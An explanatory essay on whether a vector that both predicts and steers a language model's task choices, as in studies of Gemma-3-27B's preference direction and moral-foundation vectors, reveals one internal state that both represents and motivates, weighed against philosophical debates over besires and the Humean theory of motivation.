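# Does one vector that both probes and steers a language model show one state playing two roles?

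## What is the inference from a shared vector to a dual-role state?

A language model computes long lists of numbers as it predicts text one piece at a time. Researchers who study these numbers often find a vector (also a list of numbers) with two uses. Comparing it with the model's internal numbers predicts how the model evaluates something, such as which of two tasks it will choose. Adding it to those numbers changes the choice. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, fitted one such vector to the task choices of Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, and wrote that it "represents and controls preference". On its strongest reading, such a finding suggests a dual-role state, one internal state that both represents how things are and moves the system to act. Whether the finding supports that reading depends a good deal on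 what the comparison and the addition each involve.

### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token position at a time. Each block adds its output to the list instead of overwriting it, and the running total at a token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the total into a probability for every possible next token.

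An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one token position. A model with 32 layers that processes a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 activations, each typically several thousand numbers long. To read or change an activation, a researcher must first choose a layer and a token position.

### Probing and steering

A linear probe is a set of weights, w, with one weight for each number in an activation, h. The probe's score, w·h, is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. To fit the weights, researchers collect labeled texts, record the activation each text produces at the chosen place, and let an algorithm adjust w until the scores match the labels. They then test the probe on texts not used for fitting. For example, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, read the activation at the last token of true and false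 answers, and of positive and negative reviews. The usual measure for yes-or-no labels is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

A probe that is flexible enough can reach a high AUROC by learning the task on its own, so some researchers refit it on scrambled labels as a control. Even when the probe hasn't done this, a high AUROC shows only a correlation. As Ferrando and colleagues stress, it gives no evidence that the model uses the information the probe finds.

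A simpler way to get a vector is to take the average activation for one class of inputs and subtract the average for the other. This is called the mean difference. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) averages a model's activations over responses where it was told to respond like a strategic planner, then subtracts the average over responses where it was told not to plan. The mean difference ignores how widely the activations scatter within each class. Many probes account for that scatter, so a probe and a mean difference from the same data can point in different directions.

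Steering means adding a scaled vector αv to the activation h while the model runs. α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. The model's weights don't change, and the effect ends when the adding stops. Choosing α takes care because a hard enough push in almost any direction will disturb the model. Sadeghi and Becker scale the push to the length of the activation. They also measure how much the push shifts the model's predictions on unrelated sentences, and compare vectors only at strengths where that side effect is equal.

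A toy model whose activations hold two numbers illustrates both operations. Suppose two tasks it usually chooses produce the activations (2, 3) and (4, 5), and two tasks it usually declines produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The averages are (3, 4) and (0, 0), so the mean difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8).

Now a new task produces the activation h = (1, 0.5). Its score is

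v·h = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0.

The chosen tasks score 5.0 on average and the declined ones 0, so with a cut-off halfway between them the prediction is that the model will decline. Next, add the same vector at strength 4:

h + 4v = (1 + 2.4, 0.5 + 3.2) = (3.4, 3.7).

The new activation scores 5.0, exactly the average for tasks the model chooses.

The score rose by 4 because adding α times a vector of length one always raises the score along that vector by α. This would be true even if v had nothing to do with choice. Whether the toy model now accepts the task depends on what the later layers do with (3.4, 3.7), and only an experiment can settle that. Different activations can also have the same score. Adding (0, 1) at strength 5 gives (1, 5.5), which also scores 5.0, but later layers might treat that activation quite differently.

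### Representing and motivating

The philosophical side of the inference starts from the difference between belief and desire. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated it with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys (retold in Sobel and Copp, 2001, *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*). If the purchases don't match the man's list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record because it ought to fit the world, while a desire is like the list because whoever has it tries to make the world fit. Michael Smith described this difference in causal terms. Roughly, a belief that p tends to disappear when its holder perceives that p is false, while a desire that p tends to last and disposes its holder to bring p about. Sobel and Copp doubt that this separates the two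 so neatly, since a driver can see what looks like a puddle and still believe the road is dry, and a fair-weather fan stops wanting a team to win once it starts losing.

On the Humean theory of motivation, a belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. Believing that an antibiotic will cure an infection does not make a person take it unless that person also wants to be cured, or has some other motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes this as probably still the dominant view, though its opponents hold that believing an act to be right can be enough to motivate. A single state that was both belief-like and desire-like, which philosophers call a besire, would motivate without a separate desire. Smith argued that such a state is incoherent, since nothing can be supposed to fit the world and to change it at once. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire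 Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, answers that the two roles need not concern the same content. The belief that racism is wrong brings a desire that there be less racism, not a desire that racism stop being wrong. On Holton's account, the remaining objection to besires is that a third kind of state is unnecessary if pairs of beliefs and desires explain everything.

A real besire inside a language model would bear on that argument from economy, but it would count against only some Humeans. If the model counts as an agent, the besire would be a counterexample to the view that the Humean theory holds for every possible agent. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, claims the theory only for human beings and allows that other agents may be built differently, so his version would not be affected.

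### The inference in four steps

Set out in full, the reasoning runs:

1. The score along the vector predicts how the model evaluates things.
2. Adding the vector changes the model's behaviour to match.
3. So what the score reads is what drives the behaviour.
4. So one state in the model has both roles: it represents how things are, and it moves the model to act.

Steps 1 and 2 are independent experimental premises, best checked against the strongest published cases. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists them as separate hypotheses, one that a probe can measure a concept and the other that a steering vector can modify it. Both premises are also stated in terms of "the vector", which assumes that a probe and a steering vector can be the same direction. That assumption needs defending, because a probe maps activations to scores, whereas a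 steering vector is a displacement. Where the best direction for reading a concept differs from the best direction for writing it, the difference also needs explaining.

Most can go wrong at step 3. The score might track a by-product of the model's evaluation that accompanies the choice without producing it. The added vector might change behaviour by a route that the model never takes on ordinary text. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) are otherwise enthusiastic about steering, but they warn in *From Weights to Activations* that modifying a model's behaviour does not mean that one has captured its underlying reasoning. Testing this step requires checking whether an injected vector acts as the natural state does. It also requires mediation tests, which hold the supposed cause fixed and check whether the input still affects the behaviour.

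Even if step 3 withstands those objections, step 4 still needs a way of counting states, since two functions might share one direction without being one state. For the conclusion to follow, "represents" in step 4 also has to mean more than "predicts" does in step 1, because a plain desire would pass steps 1 to 3. If someone could measure hunger inside an animal, the measurement would predict eating, and increasing the hunger would cause eating, but nobody would conclude that the hunger is also a belief. Gilg and colleagues go beyond prediction and control by requiring that the score for a given task change when the model's evaluation of that task changes. They also separate evaluative representations from descriptive ones (an ice cream as good, as against an ice cream as cold). But a good measure of desire would meet the added requirement too.

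### Four things called "the vector"

Some of the inference's pull comes from the word "vector" itself, which covers several things that can come apart.

The vector is an array of a few thousand numbers, and experimenters often use the same array to probe a model and to steer it. In *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns word order in pairs such as "salt and pepper", the steering vector is the rescaled average of the weights from several fitted probes. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), one array for a character trait is used to score the model's activations at layer 20, then multiplied by a coefficient and added at the same layer. The array is the same in both uses because the experimenters reused it, and this would be true whatever the model was like inside.

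A direction is an array considered without its length, so (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) have the same direction. Each direction belongs to a particular space, such as the activations at layer 20 of one model. The same numbers may mean something else at layer 30, or nothing in another model. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location inside it, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

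The physical state occurs on a particular run, when the activation at a given layer and token has a large component along the direction. One prompt can produce many such states, and researchers may read one and change another. Gilg and colleagues fit their probe at the token that ends the user's turn, but they steer by adding the vector across the tokens that describe the tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, the probe generalises best at layer 32, while steering has its greatest effect at layer 23. The effect of adding the vector at the task tokens may well travel forward, through attention, to the final token and to later layers. If so, there are at least two states, one of which causes the other, rather than one state with two roles.

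The last thing is a functional role, the sense of "role" that matters for belief and desire. It consists of what typically causes a state and what the state causes in turn. On the view called representationalism, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains it, a system believes that p only if it has an internal state that represents p and plays the right causal part in the system. An activation can play a causal part through the layers before and after it, while an array stored in a file cannot. But the same paper expresses doubt that a representation counts as a belief if it guides behaviour under some prompts and not others, so successful steering in one question format is weak evidence of a functional role. For dispositionalists, according to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), believing or desiring something is a matter of having suitable dispositions across actual and possible circumstances, and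 those dispositions need not correspond to any single internal item. A dispositionalist could therefore accept every measurement in steps 1 and 2, and agree that one activation explains both, without thinking that this settles how many attitudes the model has.

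## What would make it one state with two roles rather than two states?

Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether moral judgement involves one state with two roles or two states. Michael Smith's part of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) opens with three claims that are each plausible but look inconsistent together. They are that judging an act right expresses a belief, that anyone who makes that judgement has some motive to do the act, and that motives consist partly of desires. If all three are true, having a certain belief guarantees having a certain desire. Humeans find this hard to accept because they think beliefs and desires are distinct existences, meaning that either could be present without the other.

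J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire" in 1986, as Edwards records in *The Many Faces of Besire Theory* (2011). A besire would remove the conflict, but it has to be one state in a fairly demanding sense. Nick Zangwill, a critic of the idea, wrote that besires "are not supposed to be gerrymandered mereological sums of two states". A mereological sum is any set of things taken together as one, such as a shoe and the moon. Anyone who has a belief and a desire also has their sum, so if a sum were enough for a besire, finding one would be no discovery.

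### Could either role be present without the other?

Smith decides whether there is one state or two by asking whether one role could exist without the other. On his view, anyone who believes in besires must say that the belief-like part and the desire-like part cannot separate, "not even modally", meaning not in any possible case. A single possible case of separation would therefore refute the theory. Smith's example is a depressed man who may still judge that he ought to visit his sick father but feel no pull to go.

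Park (2013), in *Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment*, gives a plainer case. A thirsty person believes that there is water in the refrigerator and wants to open it. She then notices a bottle on the table and drinks that instead. She no longer wants to open the refrigerator, but she still believes there is water in it. The strength of her belief also depends on how clearly she saw the water, while the strength of her desire depends on how much water her body lacks. The example convincingly separates the belief from the desire, but most besire theorists wouldn't call this belief a besire. They usually have moral beliefs in mind, and a belief about where the water is doesn't evaluate anything.

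Defenders of besires can answer both cases by saying that when the motivation disappears, the besire has gone and a different state, a plain belief, has replaced it. When milk sours it stays white and stops being sweet, but nobody concludes that the glass held two liquids, one white and one sweet. Sergio Tenenbaum, whom Park quotes, gives this kind of reply about people who sincerely call an act right but aren't moved to do it. He says they don't fully grasp what they are judging, or they lack the belief that a motivated person has. *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism* (Bromwich 2009) adds some evidence against Smith's assumption that depression removes motivation and leaves judgement alone. Clinical studies find that depressed people also have an unduly negative view of themselves, their surroundings and their future. These findings weaken Smith's case, though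 he needs only one possible person who loses motivation while their judgement stays intact.

If missing motivation is the only sign that the belief has changed, the same reply can be given to every counterexample, and no case could count against besires. Park asks what the unmotivated person has, if it isn't a moral belief. *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* suggests that the two sides may be using "belief" differently, since people ordinarily distinguish thin belief, roughly taking something to be so, from thick belief, which requires more. A depressed person could then keep the thin belief and lose the thick one. This might settle the dispute over the word, but a thick belief could still be either one state or a thin belief plus a desire.

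The reply is fair only if there is independent evidence of a change, which researchers can look for in a language model. Suppose a model stops choosing a task but still describes the task's merits as before, draws the same conclusions from them and produces the same probe score. Saying that the model is now in a different representing state would be little more than relabelling.

A state can keep its role in producing an action even when the action doesn't occur. Bromwich points out that a fragile glass that lands on foam doesn't break but is still fragile. Similarly, a state may make an action more likely but be outweighed by other influences. The test should therefore look for a change in how likely the action is, which a language model's output probabilities can show even when its final choice stays the same.

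Failing to separate the two roles is much weaker evidence for one state than separating them would be for two. Thunder never comes without lightning, but they are two events, and the lightning causes the thunder.

### Can one number measure both belief and desire?

Zangwill objects to besires with a case in which two people are equally sure that taking a bribe is wrong, and neither is depressed or irrational, yet one cares more about morality and refuses while the other accepts. He explains the difference by a desire that is separate from the moral belief. In *The indifference argument* (2008), he uses the same point about indifference to argue against any necessary link between judgement and motivation, and he argues that calling the indifferent person irrational doesn't save the link. Park also rejects besires but thinks the bribe case doesn't refute them, because a besire could have both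 a degree of confidence and a strength of motivation, and the two people's besires could differ only in strength.

A philosopher can give that answer, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to find a besire in a score. The score along a direction is a single number, so it can measure both confidence and motivation only if they rise and fall together.

David Lewis examined this sort of link in "Desire as Belief" (1988). The thesis, as Hájek and Pettit state it in "Desire Beyond Belief" (2004), is that a rational agent's desire for a thing is as strong as the agent's confidence that the thing is good. Lewis formalized the thesis in decision theory and refuted it. A small example shows the core of the problem.

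Suppose that Ana is 50% confident that taking a certain job would be good. The thesis then says that her desire to take it has strength 0.5. She is also 75% confident that at least one of two things is true: she will take the job, or taking it would be good. A reliable friend tells her that at least one of them is indeed true, and nothing more. Her confidence that the job would be good rises to

0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67.

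In the decision theory that Lewis used, her desire for the job is the average value of the ways things might go, weighted by their probability given that she takes it. The friend's news is true in all the cases where she takes the job, so it rules none of them out and her desire stays at 0.5. Her belief rises to 0.67, so the two are no longer equal.

The proof is still in dispute. Hájek and Pettit avoid its conclusion by letting what counts as good depend partly on the agent's own state of mind, so that "taking the job would be good" can express a different proposition once Ana has heard the news. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, argues that the proof rests on a false assumption. The proof also concerns ideally rational agents, which language models may not be. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, recommends a different thesis, that a rational person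 desires things to a degree equal to their expected goodness, and argues that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. If he is right, then whether or not the proof succeeds, even a perfect match between how good a model expects a task to be and how strongly it is moved to do the task would not show whether the model has one state or two.

### Roles and what fills them

A role is a pattern of causes and effects, and whatever has those causes and effects in a particular system fills the role. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a two-metal strip bends as the room cools until it touches a contact and starts the furnace. The bend fills two roles because it both tracks the temperature and starts the furnace.

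It would be odd to call the bend in the thermostat's strip a besire, because its effect depends on the dial. Turning the dial moves the contact, so the same bend starts the furnace at one setting and does nothing at another. A Humean would compare the bend to a belief and the dial setting to a desire. Pushing the strip with a finger will start the furnace in a warm room, but interfering with a belief has the same kind of effect in a system that already has a desire.

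Steering results can be read the same way. The vector might change something belief-like, while the prompt, or weights in later layers fixed by training, plays the role of a desire. So a state has both roles only if it moves the system to act without an independent desire. Bromwich uses Mark van Roojen's definition of independence, under which a desire is independent of a belief when the belief neither entails the desire nor partly consists of it.

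Even a filler that met this condition would not automatically be one mental state. Some philosophers identify a mental state with the role, or with having something that fills it. For them, one filler of two roles gives two mental states, much as one person who is a club's treasurer and its goalkeeper holds two posts. Others, including Lewis, identify the mental state with the filler, so the belief and the desire could turn out to be the same thing under two descriptions. But a besire needs a tighter connection than a shared filler. The treasurer could stop being goalkeeper and remain treasurer, whereas a besire that fills one role thereby fills the other.

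Smith requires the two roles to be inseparable in every possible case. Taken literally, this would rule out every activation, because any activation could occur in a model whose later layers didn't use it. For a claim about one trained model, it is more reasonable to hold the weights fixed and ask whether the roles separate under any of the prompts and interventions possible for that model.

The answer also depends on how finely we specify what fills the two roles. Park cites a study of rats in which one brain region, the rostral AGm, took part both in choosing an action and in valuing it, and takes this as a hint that separate neural processes underlie belief and motivation. The finding looks closer to evidence that one thing fills both roles, but a brain region contains many neurons, and two separate states could easily occupy it.

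### Whether a network has states to count

All of this assumes that a network contains distinct states. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, doubted that one class of networks does. They argued that everyday psychology treats beliefs and desires as functionally discrete, so that a person can gain or lose one at a time. For example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Everyday psychology also assumes that one state can be active while another is idle. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and wants to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would be enough to take her to the office. On a given day, only the second may have caused her to go.

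They then trained a small network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge whether each of 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", was true or false. Every answer drew on many of the connections and hidden units, and each connection helped to store many propositions. They trained a second network on the same propositions plus one more. It differed from the first in many places, and no identifiable part of it held the extra proposition. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition caused a particular answer, and argued that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs.

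Ramsey and colleagues conceded that the argument would be in serious trouble if someone discovered a hidden code in which such networks store propositions separately. A direction in a language model's activations is a candidate for such a code. Critics had already suggested that the pattern across the four hidden units was the belief, and Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last for years while an activation pattern vanishes with the input. That is a good objection to treating an activation as a standing belief, such as the belief that kangaroos are marsupials, but it is much weaker against a claim about a passing state, such as a model's evaluation of a task while it is choosing.

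Alice's two desires pose a harder problem for the inference from steering. Strengthening her wish to send e-mail might well make her go to the office, even if that wish had played no part in her previous trips. Similarly, a steering experiment shows that pushing along the vector can change behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the state that the probe reads played any part in behaviour on ordinary runs.

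### The problem of grain

Some of the disagreement about whether there is one state or two comes from describing the system at different levels. Ramsey and colleagues intended their network as a psychological theory that competes with others. They accepted that someone could instead treat such a network as the machinery that runs a psychology of ordinary beliefs, as circuits run a program.

Whether we find one state or two in a transformer depends heavily on how finely we divide its computation. An activation at layer 20 affects the output through the layers above it. If each layer's activation counts as a separate state, no state at layer 20 affects the output directly, and each state that represents something produces a separate state that motivates. If everything between the prompt and the answer counts as one state, that state both represents and motivates. Each conclusion follows from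 how we define a state, without any experiment.

So "acts directly" only makes sense relative to a list of variables. A variable on the list acts directly on behaviour if changing it changes the behaviour while every other variable on the list stays fixed. Suppose E is the model's evaluation of a task at layer 20, M is a variable at layer 30 that favours choosing the task, and E affects the choice only by changing M. Then E acts directly on the choice if the list contains only E and the choice, but not if it also contains M.

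There can still be good reasons to put M on the list, so the answer isn't arbitrary. If M only passes on what E supplies, it is part of how E works, just as the motor nerves are part of how a desire moves an arm. There is more reason to count M as a separate motivating state if other things also feed into it, such as a direct order from the user, and if it can favour the task when E doesn't. The residual stream complicates this a little, because what layer 20 writes may still be there at layer 30, and a component that has only persisted is hardly a new state.

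### Four rival explanations

Suppose a model must choose between writing a poem and sorting a list. The score along one vector predicts when it will pick the poem, and adding that vector makes it pick the poem more often. Once we fix the level of description, four explanations fit both findings.

1. One dual-role state. A single state represents the poem as the better task and moves the model to choose it, without an independent desire. The probe reads this state and the injection strengthens it.
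2. Two states that occur together. One state represents the poem as better and another moves the model to choose it. Something earlier, perhaps the wording of the prompt, usually produces both. A vector fitted to ordinary prompts can pick up a mixture of the two, so adding it pushes both.
3. A representing state that produces a separate motivating state. The model represents the poem as better, and this brings about a further state that moves it to choose. The injection strengthens the representation and the usual consequences follow.
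4. A readable state with no natural part in the behaviour. The score tracks a by-product that accompanies the choice on ordinary prompts and does nothing to bring it about. The injection changes the choice by another route.

More than one of these could be partly true, since only some of the injection's effect may follow the model's usual path. Telling them apart requires experiments that hold one candidate state fixed while changing another.

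### What each side would accept as evidence

A correlation between evaluation and motivation would not persuade Humeans or their opponents, because both can already explain it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people's motivation ordinarily shifts when their moral judgements change. Humeans can attribute this shift to a standing desire to do what is right, and their opponents can attribute it to the nature of the judgement.

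Explanation 3 doesn't settle the matter either, because it has a Humean and an anti-Humean version. In the Humean version, the representation produces a motive only with the help of an existing desire, like the dial setting on the thermostat. Some anti-Humeans don't appeal to besires and hold that a belief can produce a new desire without the help of an existing one. The anti-Humean version of Explanation 3 would therefore conflict with the Humean view, as Explanation 1 would.

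PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* points out that philosophers often use "desire" for any state that motivates. On that usage, a dual-role state is a desire by definition, so it can't count against the Humean view that motivation requires desire. Evidence could bear on the stronger Humean claim that a belief always needs a separate desire to motivate.

Choices alone can't test that claim, because any choice reflects both a belief and a desire. *AI Wellbeing* quotes Robert Stalnaker's definitions, which explain each in terms of the other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief were true. A useful experiment therefore has to change either the belief or the desire and keep the other fixed.

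For example, researchers could tell the model to choose whichever task it considers worse. Suppose the score still ranks the poem above the list and the model still describes the poem as the better task, but it now picks the list. A Humean would say that the desire has changed while the belief has stayed the same. A besire theorist could answer that the old push toward the poem is still there but the instruction has outweighed it. If so, a higher score for the poem should still make the model somewhat more likely to choose it. If a higher score instead makes the model less likely to choose the poem, the old push is gone, and the besire theorist would have to show that the representing state itself has changed.

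Suppose instead that the state kept pushing the model toward the poem whatever goals, instructions or role researchers gave it, and that they found no separate motivating state at the chosen level of description. An anti-Humean would count this as strong evidence for a dual-role state. A Humean could still suppose that a desire fixed in the weights had been contributing all along. But if nothing could change that desire without also changing the representation, it would be hard to argue that the two were independent. Humeans reject besires on grounds of economy, and the same argument would then count against the extra desire.

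## What are the strongest cases of one direction that both reads and steers?

The best evidence so far comes from the preference vector that Gilg and colleagues fitted, because they tested for more than prediction and control. They were looking for an evaluative representation, meaning a representation of how favourable something is to the model in its current context, and they require three properties of it:

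1. The score predicts what the model prefers, across tasks and contexts.
2. The score for a task changes when the model's evaluation of that task changes.
3. Steering along the direction changes what the model chooses.

An earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, described evaluative representations as internal states that encode "how much do i want this?" and help drive choice. That is close to a definition of desire, and a plain desire could have all three properties.

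### Fitting the preference vector

Gilg and colleagues started with 6,000 tasks from five public collections, ranging from everyday chatbot requests and competition mathematics to requests for help with crimes. They showed the model two tasks at a time, in random order, and let it choose which one to complete. They then gave each task a number, its utility, so that differences in utility predict these choices as well as possible. Their statistical method assumes that a task's appeal varies a little from one occasion to the next. If the appeal of two tasks varies independently and by the same amount, and their utilities differ by one standard deviation of that variation, the language model should pick the higher-rated task about 76% of the time.

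Next they gave the model each task alone, recorded the activation at the token that ends the user's turn, and fitted a linear probe to predict the task's utility from that activation. On tasks not used in the fitting, the probe's scores correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger open-weight model. When they tested the probe on a topic left entirely out of the fitting, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

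A probe could predict a model's choices without reading any evaluation. If a model tends to choose against harmful requests, a probe that only recognises harmful requests can predict some of its choices. To check for this, Gilg and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to a text encoder, a separate model that summarises a text's content as numbers. The probes on Gemma and Qwen both beat the encoder's probe, and by a wider margin on unseen topics. The encoder's probe is a fairly strong baseline because it was fitted to the same utilities and so may have picked up some evaluation.

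The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, although nobody fitted it to do so. The average scores of true and false statements are 1.9 standard deviations apart on Gemma and 1.3 on Qwen. Gilg and colleagues count this as generalisation, but the vector may read something broader than preference. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) describes an axis that encodes both what a model rates as good and what it accepts as true. Steering models along this axis led them to produce reasoning that fit the new verdict, even when this made them less accurate. If Gemma's vector is something like this axis, the state it reads is more like a belief than the word "preference" suggests.

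### Does the score follow the evaluation?

The second property matters most for telling an evaluation from a description, because changing someone's opinion of a task doesn't change the task's description. In the simplest test, Gilg and colleagues added an instruction such as "You adore cheese." On tasks about the named subject, the change in the score correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. The correlation was still 0.88 when they set two preferences against each other, for example by telling the model that it loves cheese and finds mathematics tedious, then offering it a mathematics problem about cheese. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography from liking a subject to disliking it. Out of 50 tasks, the one about that subject usually showed the largest difference in score (in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma).

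Their most striking test uses 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. They wrote an answer that fulfilled the request into the model's turn and read the score at the end of it. By default, the harmful items scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones on average. When they prompted Gemma to be Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty for its own sake, the harmful items scored 1.15 higher. With the text encoder's probe on the same conversations, the gap shrank from −3.23 to −1.01, but the harmful items still scored lower.

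The clean flip occurs only on Gemma, and only at the end of the prefilled answer, so the result is harder to reproduce than the headline numbers suggest. At the end of the user's turn, and at both positions on Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless items shrinks toward zero but doesn't reverse, and the encoder's gap does the same. The encoder's scores also respond to instructions, since its scores for true and false statements reverse when the prompt orders the model to lie.

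Less dramatic evidence points the same way as the flip. The evil persona's utilities correlate with the default assistant's at −0.15, so a probe that had only learned the assistant's preferences should do worse than guessing. Instead, the assistant's probe makes predictions that correlate weakly but positively with the evil persona's utilities, at +0.24. The same kind of advantage appeared for all 42 ordered pairs of the seven personas. It did not persist when Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic persona into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt. The assistant's probe then made predictions that correlated with the new utilities at −0.10.

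The simplest form of the by-product explanation (Explanation 4) becomes less likely, because a by-product of the task's topic or wording would not follow the model's evaluation when the instructions or character change. The direction could still be a by-product of the evaluation itself, and only interventions can test for that.

### Steering the choice

In the steering experiment, Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks, added the vector to the activations at one task's tokens (the steered task) and subtracted it at the other's. Gemma chose the steered task about 1% of the time at a strength of −0.06 times the average activation's length, and about 99% of the time at +0.06. They tested 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders, and the effect was about as large when one task was harmful and the other benign. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, so the result depends on the vector's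 direction.

Gilg and colleagues chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, so the endpoints are exploratory, though a swing this large hardly depends on them. Steering only one of the two tasks produced about half the swing. When both tasks were benign, nearly all of that smaller swing came from pushing a task down. They suggest the model already values most benign tasks highly, which leaves little room to push them up.

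The effect also holds when the model plays other characters. Across six prompted personas, steering with the same vector moved the average rate of choosing the steered task from about 5% to about 95%. It even made the evil persona choose harmless tasks, which counts against the idea that the vector only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely. An anti-Humean would hope to find a state like this, which motivates the model to choose a task whatever role it plays. But the persona prompts changed what the model liked. None of them told it to keep its evaluations and pick the task it considered worse, which would have separated evaluation from motivation.

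All of this steering evidence comes from one model, Gemma. The probe predicts Qwen's utilities even better, but in a pilot with ten pairs, the swing on Qwen was at most 0.06, against 0.94 on Gemma. Even when the strength was raised to twice the length of the activation, the swing never exceeded 0.17. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, and other researchers have found that adding a single vector has weaker effects in such models. A better method might work. So far, Qwen meets the first premise of the inference (the score predicts the evaluation) but not the second (adding the vector changes the behaviour).

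### Which vector went in, and where

The vector that passed Gilg and colleagues' evil-persona test may not be the one they injected to steer the model. They read that test with the probe from layer 32, where prediction on new tasks is best. For steering, they fitted a separate probe at each layer and injected it at that layer, and the effect peaked at layer 23. One footnote says the persona experiments used the layer-32 probe, but the caption to the detailed results names the layer-23 probe.

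The layer-23 probe vector both steers the model and predicts held-out utilities at about 0.87. But it reads at the end-of-turn token and steers at the task tokens, and most of the evidence that the probe's score follows changes in evaluation comes from a different vector. The two vectors may be similar, but layer 23 lies between two groups of layers whose probes differ. Probes from about layer 26 onward point in much the same direction, while those from the first 17 layers are nearly perpendicular to the late ones.

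Gilg and colleagues also tested how the end-of-turn token affects a choice, using an interchange intervention, which replaces some of the model's activations with their values from another real input. They showed Gemma the same two tasks in the opposite order, copied the activation at the end-of-turn token, and pasted it into the original run. Pasting at every layer reversed 57% of choices. Pasting at one layer at a time had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed more than half of choices at layers 28 to 34, and had no effect from layer 35 onward. The probe can still read preference well beyond layer 35.

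They then tested what the pasted activation carries. In a smaller sample, pasting normally reversed 84% of choices. When they replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, pasting still reversed 31%. So part of what the end-of-turn token holds is a position, roughly "take the second one", rather than an evaluation of either task.

Steering works on the task tokens at layers 17 to 26, and the end-of-turn token then carries the choice at layers 28 to 34. This sequence looks more like a representing state that produces a separate motivating state (Explanation 3) than like one state with both roles. A defender of the dual-role reading could reply that the later activation only passes on an evaluation that was already motivating the model. The positional part makes this reply harder to defend, because it can direct a choice between tasks that the evaluation was not about.

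Gilg and colleagues also removed the direction by subtracting the activation's component along the vector at every token, which leaves a score of zero. They then asked the model to choose again. Its choices matched the originals in 98 to 99% of pairs, even when they removed the direction at layer 23. Removing a random direction changed more choices, with 75 to 96% agreement. This is puzzling, since a random direction among 5,376 dimensions should carry very little of any activation. They interpret the results to mean that the model spreads the computation over many directions and can manage without this one.

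The by-product explanation predicts this result, because removing something that only accompanies the choice leaves the choice the same. Redundancy predicts it too, because a model that stores an evaluation in several places can lose one copy. The result makes it hard to believe that the model's choices depend on the component along this one vector. Gilg and colleagues claim that the direction exists and has the three properties, not that it is unique or necessary, and their evidence supports that claim well for Gemma.

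### Moral foundations in 14 models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied many more models with a simpler method. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation they assembled about 200 one-sentence scenes of someone violating it, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play. They also assembled about 200 scenes that break a social convention without being immoral. Each foundation's vector is the mean difference between its scenes and these unconventional ones. Without that comparison, a vector for care might respond to any behaviour that people disapprove of.

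They computed the vectors in 14 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. To test whether the vectors could also read the foundations, they used them to score Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. Every foundation was readable in all seven base models (the versions before training as assistants), but only weakly. Even at the best layer, the typical AUROC was 0.61 for authority and 0.56 for loyalty. Some drop was likely because the posts are messier than the scenes, but these scores are far below the preference probe's accuracy.

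To test steering, they added each vector while the model answered a standard questionnaire about moral values on a five-point scale. They varied the strength from −20% to +20% of the activation's usual length and measured the average rating implied by the model's output probabilities. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating on questions about that foundation rose almost linearly with strength. Steering had little effect on general ability. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 points in the 11 models they checked.

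Two things make the figure of 68 out of 70 less impressive. Yu and colleagues chose the layer for each combination by looking for a steep, linear response on this same questionnaire, and most models have dozens of layers to choose from. The figure also covers only the questions that match each vector, so a vector that made a model agree more with everything would pass.

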